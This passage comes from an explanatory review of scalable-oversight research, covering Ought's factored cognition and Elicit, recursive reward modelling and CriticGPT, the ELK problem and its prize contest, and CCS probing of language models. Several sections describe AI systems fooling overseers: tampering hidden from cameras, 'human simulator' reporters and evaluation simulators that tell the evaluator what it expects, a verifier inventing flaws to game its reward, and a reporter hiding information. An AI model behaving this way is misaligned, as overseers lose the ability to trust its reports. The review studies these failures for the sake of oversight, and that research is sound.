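Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, replied that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicts of interest among their members, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that people also struggle to share information about costs. Another commenter gave the example of housemates who trusted one another but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that effort by letting everyone do as they liked, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

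Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that copies of a model can all follow an elaborate procedure designed only once, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed that this was an advantage, but said that if the method's success depended on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people first.

Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He expected one of the problems to take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, and thought a later player might ignore the notes and just solve it. According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, this is roughly what happened. Both a critic and a defender expected this result, so it can't do much to settle their disagreement. Wentworth's point about parts that are difficult to split is the hardest to answer, because a few successful examples would not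 refute it.

### Elicit and the choice of tasks

Ought ended its experiments on judging arguments in late 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. Ought then found that good forecasts mostly depended on good research, and turned Elicit into an assistant that finds and summarises academic papers and answers questions about them.

In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, someone asked why Ought was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Stuhlmüller replied that in the early experiments "choosing the right task felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism", and about as hard as making the mechanism work properly. Ought could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasting questions. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would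 have tested it better. Their findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. Plans for deployment gave them a clearer idea of which research would be useful, which helped them choose tasks. Stuhlmüller suspected that specifying tasks was "a pretty underrated obstacle for many alignment researchers".

Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the best way to fix a problem for a product's users might be to switch to a larger model, but researchers would learn nothing about splitting questions from that. The most useful feature to build can also differ from the most informative experiment to run.

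### Supervising the process

Ought now described its aim as supervising processes instead of outcomes. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022, contrasts outcome-based AI systems, which learn whatever produces good final results, with process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand and supervise directly.

Suppose a company wants an AI adviser on hiring and product launches. It could train the adviser on how much money past decisions made, or train it to make decisions that look sound to a well-informed supervisor before the results are known. The second approach doesn't require waiting for them, so it could also apply to questions about policy or the distant future. It gives the adviser no reward for manipulating the measure of success.

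This depends on splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so factored cognition remained the central problem. The supervisor's judgement also becomes the standard, and a step can look sound but be wrong. Ought expected strong pressure to train whole systems on their results instead, since doing so almost always improves whichever result is measured. It noted that systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

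In Elicit, the question "Was this study double-blind?" could become "Did the participants know who received the treatment?" and "Did the researchers know?" One of these leads to the question "Was there a placebo?", which leads to "Which paragraphs mention placebos?" and finally "Does this paragraph say there was a placebo?" A model can answer the last question by giving a confidence level and pointing to the relevant words.

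Ought was now using models for the work people had done in the early experiments, though Stuhlmüller said the models were barely good enough to replace crowd workers. In September 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source library for building programs out of many calls to language models. Ought's *Updates* lists it with the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial. Outsiders could then try splitting questions without building an app like Mosaic or recruiting participants.

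### The separation from Ought

Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users when Ought described its plans in April 2022, and about 10,000 that August. By the time it became an independent company in September 2023, Elicit reported more than 200,000. Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake (Ought, 2023). The board that approved the sale included Christiano and Evans. The new company, a public benefit corporation, raised $9 million, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

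Elicit kept the goal of helping people with open-ended questions and the practice of giving a model a small question and a small piece of text. It did not continue the earlier research's use of dishonest experts or its experiments on how well splitting questions works, and it did not adopt the amplification loop. Elicit's users can open a paper and check an answer themselves, which they couldn't do with the questions that loop was meant for.

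## Recursive reward modelling: book summaries and critic models

Ought had to build its own software, recruit participants and search for suitable tasks, whereas OpenAI researchers working on recursive reward modelling, a related proposal, could start with the company's existing models, paid raters and training pipeline. Recursive reward modelling is a useful comparison because parts of it have since been used in production.

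### Training helpers for the raters

Leike and colleagues begin by using ordinary RLHF to train a model, A₁, that helps people evaluate outputs on a harder task. Raters use A₁'s help when the developer trains A₂ on that task, then use A₂'s help to evaluate A₃, and so on.

For a model that writes research papers, the helper might be a reviewer that looks for mistakes in the experiments. Someone has to rate the reviewer's work too, but a review is shorter than a research project and should be easier to judge. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them. They describe the method as a form of iterated amplification that learns from rewards instead of by imitation.

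Each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it helps with. The raters also have to check everything that matters, because training could push the model being trained in any direction on an aspect nobody evaluates. For example, if raters get help judging a novel's plot and grammar but not its originality, the model might learn to plagiarise. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model, and they stressed that success was not guaranteed.

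### Summaries of summaries

Leike and Christiano managed the OpenAI team behind *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels:

1. A program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins roughly ten of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
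4. This continues until there is one summary of the whole book.

Raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later, for RLHF, they compared pairs of the model's summaries, which was about three times as fast as writing summaries. At the higher levels, they read the model's summaries instead of the book. If they had read whole books, each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

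To test the result, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's summaries out of 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

Some errors came from splitting up the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, lacking the wider context, reported a marriage proposal. Raters at the next level judged a summary only against the text the model was given, so they would have counted a summary that repeated the proposal as accurate. The project differed from the 2018 scheme in that the lower-level summaries replaced the book, whereas Leike's helpers were supposed to make it easier to examine.

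Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, which suggests that errors accumulate across levels, at least when nobody checks the lower levels against the source. Training on the whole tree of summaries was no better than training on the first group of passages and their joint summary, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that each round of training changes the summaries that the higher levels receive, so the model keeps receiving inputs unlike those it trained on.

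### Noticing a flaw and stating it

In OpenAI's next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries, using critiques written by humans. Raters who saw up to eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters without help, in about the same time. Raters with critiques found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without them.

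To check whether raters were just accepting bad criticism, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional critiques were not much worse.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the models pointed out all the flaws they noticed. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways:

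- By the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw.
- By the model's written critiques, with people judging which critique identified the more serious flaw.

If a model's estimates of answer quality pick better answers than its critiques do, it probably detects flaws that the critiques leave out. For summaries, the estimates did pick better answers, and the gap stayed about the same size as models got more capable. On simpler artificial tasks the results were mixed, and for addition the critiques did better. A less interesting explanation is also possible for the gap in summaries. The model might mark an answer down because its style resembles a careless writer's, without having detected any particular flaw.

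A critic can't help a rater with a flaw it doesn't put into words. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this may be a core difficulty of alignment, and cited the ELK report. They also gave an example in which evaluation doesn't get easier at each step. Judging a plan for climate change may require answers to economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

Saunders and colleagues stopped before the training step of recursive reward modelling. They listed training on the assisted ratings as future work, followed by "critiquers of critiquers".

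### CriticGPT and its false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described them, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

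In one example, ChatGPT had to write code that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder with a name starting with "safedir" would also pass.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also made more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

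To adjust this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

Here r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique complains about, and λ is the weight given to h. A higher λ catches more bugs but produces more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

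CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT's existing training data, most of which was not code. It flagged some answers that a rater had called flawless, and contractors who reviewed these with the critique found a serious problem in 24% of them. Without critiques, second raters found a serious problem in 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques help reviewers, because CriticGPT had already picked out the answers most likely to be bad.

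McAleese and colleagues never tested whether assisted ratings lead to a better model, because training models with and without them would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but noted that a critic could also introduce consistent biases.

These projects had advantages that Ought lacked. CriticGPT took its raters, and almost all the answers it criticised, from ChatGPT's training, and both models started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Planted flaws also provided ground truth on tasks without an answer key. Saunders and colleagues released their data but warned that others might struggle to replicate the work, because it needed large models, a lot of human labour and several rounds of training.

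### What OpenAI put into use

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) said that CriticGPT had influenced its methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". That remark was about code review, and the paper did not report whether ChatGPT's raters ever used CriticGPT.

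CriticGPT's successor is a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, while CriticGPT was given only a short answer. By late 2025 it was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside users. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

False alarms mattered even more here, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore wanted comments with a high expected value:

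$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Each C is a cost. A comment is worth making if the damage it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the comment is right, exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. To meet this condition, they accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs.

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented production use of scalable oversight protocols. OpenAI's reviewer is an exception if a single critic that advises a person counts as one. This kind of critic is the part of recursive reward modelling that has clearly reached production.

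According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI uses separate automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks can be oversensitive, since no developer has to read the problems they flag, and they can use extra information about the task. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a similar approach for an open model that searches for sources and writes long answers. A judge model gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item of a weighted list of criteria written for that question. Both approaches are closer to RLAIF than to Leike's scheme, because a model supplies the reward directly instead of helping a person give the rating.

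### Is checking still easier?

Recursive reward modelling depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking whether code does what the user wanted is now harder than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. Both can be true, because finding one bug is easier than establishing that there are none. The test also included only bugs that people had already confirmed, which may be easier to find.

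When the reviewer had less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The same model writes and reviews code, so it might also learn to write bugs that it misses when reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues had seen no sign that review was getting less effective, but they had no direct way to measure this.

People can also struggle to judge a critique. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions when a comment on her own code seemed wrong and it took her an hour of investigating to realise it was right. A contractor who hadn't written the code would probably have rejected the comment. This is a problem for recursion because the ratings that train a critic are only as good as people's judgement of critiques.

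### Adding more layers

McAleese and colleagues called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know when a further step would be worthwhile. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested further steps with 32 people. Some answered multiple-choice questions, others critiqued two of those answers by comparing them and giving their own, others compared two of these critiques, and so on.

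| Judging step | School mathematics, answers from people | Harder mathematics, answers and critiques from Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers alone | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| Person compares two answers | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Person compares two critiques | 90.6% | 70.3% |
| Person compares two critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 65.6% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every step, but much of the gain came from having more answers to draw on. A majority vote among people answering alone, with the same total effort as the last step, reached 85.9%. When people judged the model's work, nearly all the benefit came from the first comparison, and the last step reduced accuracy. The study used few questions, so the small differences may be noise. Wen and colleagues also found that models were poor at these higher-level critiques, so developers have little reason to add more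 layers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, nevertheless used a second layer in training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program could reliably check. Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. But the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. The experts therefore also rated its criticisms, and a "meta-verifier" learned to predict these ratings. The verifier's reward became

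$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's prediction, R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself was the judge of this.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer, whose new proofs became training data for a better verifier. At first, experts labelled these proofs with the help of the verifier's criticisms, much as Leike and colleagues had proposed. Experts also assessed the final model's proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

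Of these projects, this one came closest to the full recursion in training, and it worked well in a subject where experts largely agree on what counts as a flaw. But Shao and colleagues aimed to make a model better at mathematics, not to keep people in control of the ratings. In the last two rounds, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled all the new proofs themselves. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, which they could check because experts could still read the proofs.

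## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem posed without a method

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all aim to improve the overseer's judgement. In the 2021 ELK report, Christiano and colleagues asked what a developer can do when the overseer, even with improved judgement, misses something the model knows.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many other devices. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly.

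That search could choose actions that leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, because the video would look just as good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them. A clever enough plan could fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding cameras to catch the plans their own security system found.

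The predictor must take the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, and it tears an hour later. A predictor that forecasts the tear must in some way represent the screen. The owner would then only need an honest answer to a simple question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

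The reporter is a second output of the model, attached to the predictor, that answers such questions using the predictor's internal computations. The obvious way to train it is on questions about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about situations they can't understand.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

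| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief in full view of the camera | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera | No | No |
| The thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture of the diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases but not the third, so the training data contains only cases in which the reporters agree. If a case like the third is included, people will label it "yes", and the data will favour the human simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same reasoning to chatbots. If the truth and the questioner's beliefs agree throughout training, nothing in the training favours telling the truth.

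Translation may be the easier thing to learn, because the predictor has already computed what is happening, but this depends on how far its concepts are from ours. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". Translating between these is easy, but the predictor could also use concepts with no short description in human language. Finding the right translation in such cases is called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

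### The builder and the breaker

Each round of ARC's builder-breaker game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder either shows that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible, or starts again with a new proposal.

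To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. ARC had no formal definition of "knows" and relied on clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of a theft while its reporter reports that nothing was stolen.

One of the builder's strategies was to collect better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, so training should select against it.

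The breaker replied with a reporter that simulates a far more careful observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it would miss tampering that relies on something no person knows, such as an undiscovered physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory.

The builder also proposed penalising reporters for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video, so the direct translator can answer from early results. The human simulator needs the whole video, because a late clue such as a torn screen would change what a person believes.

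The breaker's counterexample was a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter could output "safe" as soon as the predictor's computation shows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would often answer sooner than the direct translator, so the penalty would favour it.

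Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising the reporter's total computing time, because they could not rule out that simulating a person takes longer than translating on some cleverly chosen set of questions.

### Why debate would not be enough

The builder also tried giving the human data labellers AI assistants trained by debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work, so that the assistants do research and report their findings honestly.

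Even so, people and their assistants would learn by something like science, using explanations that people can follow, while the predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The two processes may need different amounts of compute to reach the same knowledge. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a solution that adds only a little to the compute needed for training. Within that limit, the predictor could foresee some forms of tampering that people and their assistants would never understand.

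If this is right, debate could work as intended and still leave a developer unaware of important information the model has. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between the two kinds of learning, which a thought experiment can't measure.

### Why the work produced arguments and not code

A strategy loses the game if the breaker can describe one coherent world in which it fails, however unlikely that world is. A successful experiment doesn't change this, because success with one model is little evidence that the strategy would work in the world the breaker described. ARC therefore planned to start testing only when the breaker could no longer find a counterexample to a strategy, and no strategy reached that point.

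Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard partly because they feared that a method that works at human level could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. The models of 2021 were also too weak for some of these problems to appear in experiments. Finally, they could reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

They knew that many machine learning researchers were sceptical of theoretical alignment work because it gets little correction from results and is only loosely connected to real risks. They shared many of these concerns, but argued that the game provides its own correction, because an idea counts as a failure if nobody can make it precise.

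This answers the charge of vagueness fairly well, but the game can still rule out methods that would work. Christiano and colleagues accepted that plain training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones, and that researchers had not thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches. A developer choosing between two imperfect methods needs to know how often each fails, which a counterexample doesn't show. The argument that models are too weak to experiment on is also much less convincing than it was in 2021.

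In the report, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

In January 2022 ARC invited the public to take the role of builder and submit proposals. A proposal could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had published, and $50,000 if it was also new to ARC and either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea.

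According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), 197 proposals came in. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000. ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had a counterexample for each of the main winning ideas:

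| Winning idea | Why it might favour the direct translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help another AI system | Honest answers contain information that the video lacks | The reporter hides information in answers that people can't check |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | The human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering is too quick to see | A tiny change inside the predictor, like adding the word "not", can stand for a big change in the world |
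| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter may use | The human simulator needs the video, while the translator can use earlier results | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could remove the details needed to simulate a person | The best compression may itself involve simulating a person |
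| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | The translator's other answers should change in a sensible way | The reporter detects the alteration and says what a person would expect |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter needs only a small update each time | The predictor starts to work in a new way, and simulating a person is simpler than learning a new translation |

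The first idea was by far the most popular, with 16 of the 29 winning entries that ARC listed under these headings. *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022) proposes a version in which the predictor has to rely on the reporter's output to make its predictions. A human simulator would pass on less of what the model knows, so the predictions should be less accurate.

However, a dishonest reporter could also pass on information through its choice of words, which a developer can prevent by allowing only short, fixed answers. It could also do so through its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as ARC's extreme example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A developer could leave out such irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, many relevant questions can't be answered from the footage either.

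The contest is decent evidence that ELK lacked a method rather than programmers. The prize money attracted many entrants, who didn't need to write code, yet no proposal solved the problem. But the contest shared the game's limits. Its main rule gave no credit for showing that an idea works on a real network, so it could easily have failed to reward an idea that is useful in practice but fails in some imagined world.

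### From ELK to heuristic arguments

In November 2022 ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proof. In such an argument, one assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate.

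Mechanistic anomaly detection is an approach to ELK based on explaining the predictor's behavior. Someone who could explain why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond might notice when it makes that prediction for a different reason, such as a picture in front of the camera.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, illustrates this kind of estimate with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. The question is how many of them have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and suppose someone checks m of the numbers. The average of λ over all the numbers can then be estimated in two ways:

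$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\lambda(i) \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\lambda(i)$$

If 530 out of 1,000 checked numbers have an even number of prime factors, sampling gives an estimate of 53% for the whole set, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate is based on an equal split among the unchecked numbers, so it stays close to 50%.

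This would be useful for safety because a model may behave well in every test and still cause a disaster in a rare situation, or once it recognises that the tests are over. Sampling reveals such a failure only if it occurs in a sample. ARC hopes to estimate the risk from the network's weights without having seen a failure, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

ARC's central conjecture is now the matching sampling principle. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains it in the talk *Low probability estimation*: a method based on the structure of a computation should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. ARC has an algorithm that does this for the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, when the weights are random. The algorithm is more efficient than sampling on average over such networks. In 2026 ARC and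 the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. ARC can measure the accuracy of an estimate, whereas it had to judge the 2022 entries by argument.

This code runs, but it is only a toy demonstration and doesn't elicit any knowledge. A trained network has structure that a random one lacks, and according to the same account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving such structure. Anomaly detection, the step that would lead back to ELK, is even further off. Work on it is mostly on hold, and the researcher who wrote the account could not say even roughly how it would work.

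Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the agenda as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

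He thinks such a long shot is worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In reply to a comment, he named one of the main arguments against it, which is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and the danger may be that developers apply them badly. In that case, work on applying them would be more useful. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, also reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

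### The 2026 impossibility theorem

For over four years, the argument that better training data can't solve ELK rested on informal counterexamples. Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned part of that argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They used causal influence diagrams, which show facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward as points, with arrows showing which points influence which.

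In one of their examples, an AI system says whether a piece of code is correct. Let Y be the truth, E an engineer's verdict and D the system's answer. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. It can't depend on Y directly, because Y is latent for the engineer, meaning that the engineer can't observe it. If o is everything the system observes, an honest system answers

$$D = \arg\max_{y} \Pr(Y = y \mid o)$$

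with the probabilities taken from its own beliefs. The alternative is what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator:

$$D = \arg\max_{y} \Pr(E = y \mid o)$$

Suppose the system assigns a 95% probability to a program containing a bug, and a 90% probability to the engineer missing it. The honest answer is "incorrect", but the evaluation simulator would answer "correct".

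They proved two results about systems that always choose the answer with the highest expected reward. First, if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every such system is an evaluation simulator. (Random mistakes do less harm, because the system can't predict them.) Second, if the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

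The evaluator doesn't have to be a person, so the argument should also apply to a judge who has heard a debate. Debate could reduce the number of situations in which the judge is wrong, but the theorem holds as long as any remain.

The name "impossibility" is a little strong for the second result, which shows that training may go wrong, but not that it will or how often. The result depends heavily on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either system. The theorem would still hold even if gradient descent favoured honest systems, because the developers could not be certain that it did.

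The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside ontology identification, the problem ARC worried about most. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because honesty isn't guaranteed even in the easier case.

The theorem does not rule out training that uses more than the system's answers and so is not indifferent. One example is ARC's penalties on how a reporter computes its answers. Another is feedback based on a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. In 2022, ARC had told entrants that it suspected better data would not be enough and that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box".

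## Experiments on reading what a language model knows

In late 2022, researchers outside ARC began searching real language models for knowledge the models have but don't express. To get measurable results, each group replaced part of the ELK problem with something easier. They nearly always asked about things people already know, so that they could check whether a method had found the truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

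A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to look for truth in a model's activations without supplying any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write out a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
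2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word is no longer the most obvious difference.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give a probability p that each text is true.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

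$$L = \left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would achieve that, so the other term penalises outputs that don't clearly favour one answer. Probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted so that half were "yes", gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a lot of what the activations contained.

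The result closest to ELK came from misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each new question, hoping the model would continue the pattern. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models ignored the misleading examples, so this evidence comes largely from one model.

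CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate.

### Other features that pass the same test

CCS was designed in the hope that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of the questions can be. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Its loss would be zero regardless of which answers were correct.

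The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews, which a probe was supposed to sort as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

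Real data rarely contains anything so odd, but it often contains opinions. When the prompt included what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

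This seems to resemble ARC's human simulator, with Alice in place of the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe in the explicit version could have been detecting only whether two words in the prompt matched. But they expect stronger consistency tests to have the same trouble distinguishing the truth from a person's beliefs, since a capable model needs to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

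They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data varies most and uses no logic. Both methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent when the "Yes" and "No" texts are compared, and in the original datasets that feature was often truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix this by grouping similar pairs of texts and subtracting each group's average. This can remove a distraction that splits the data into clear groups, such as an added word, but it doesn't identify which remaining feature is truth.

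### Models that err on cue

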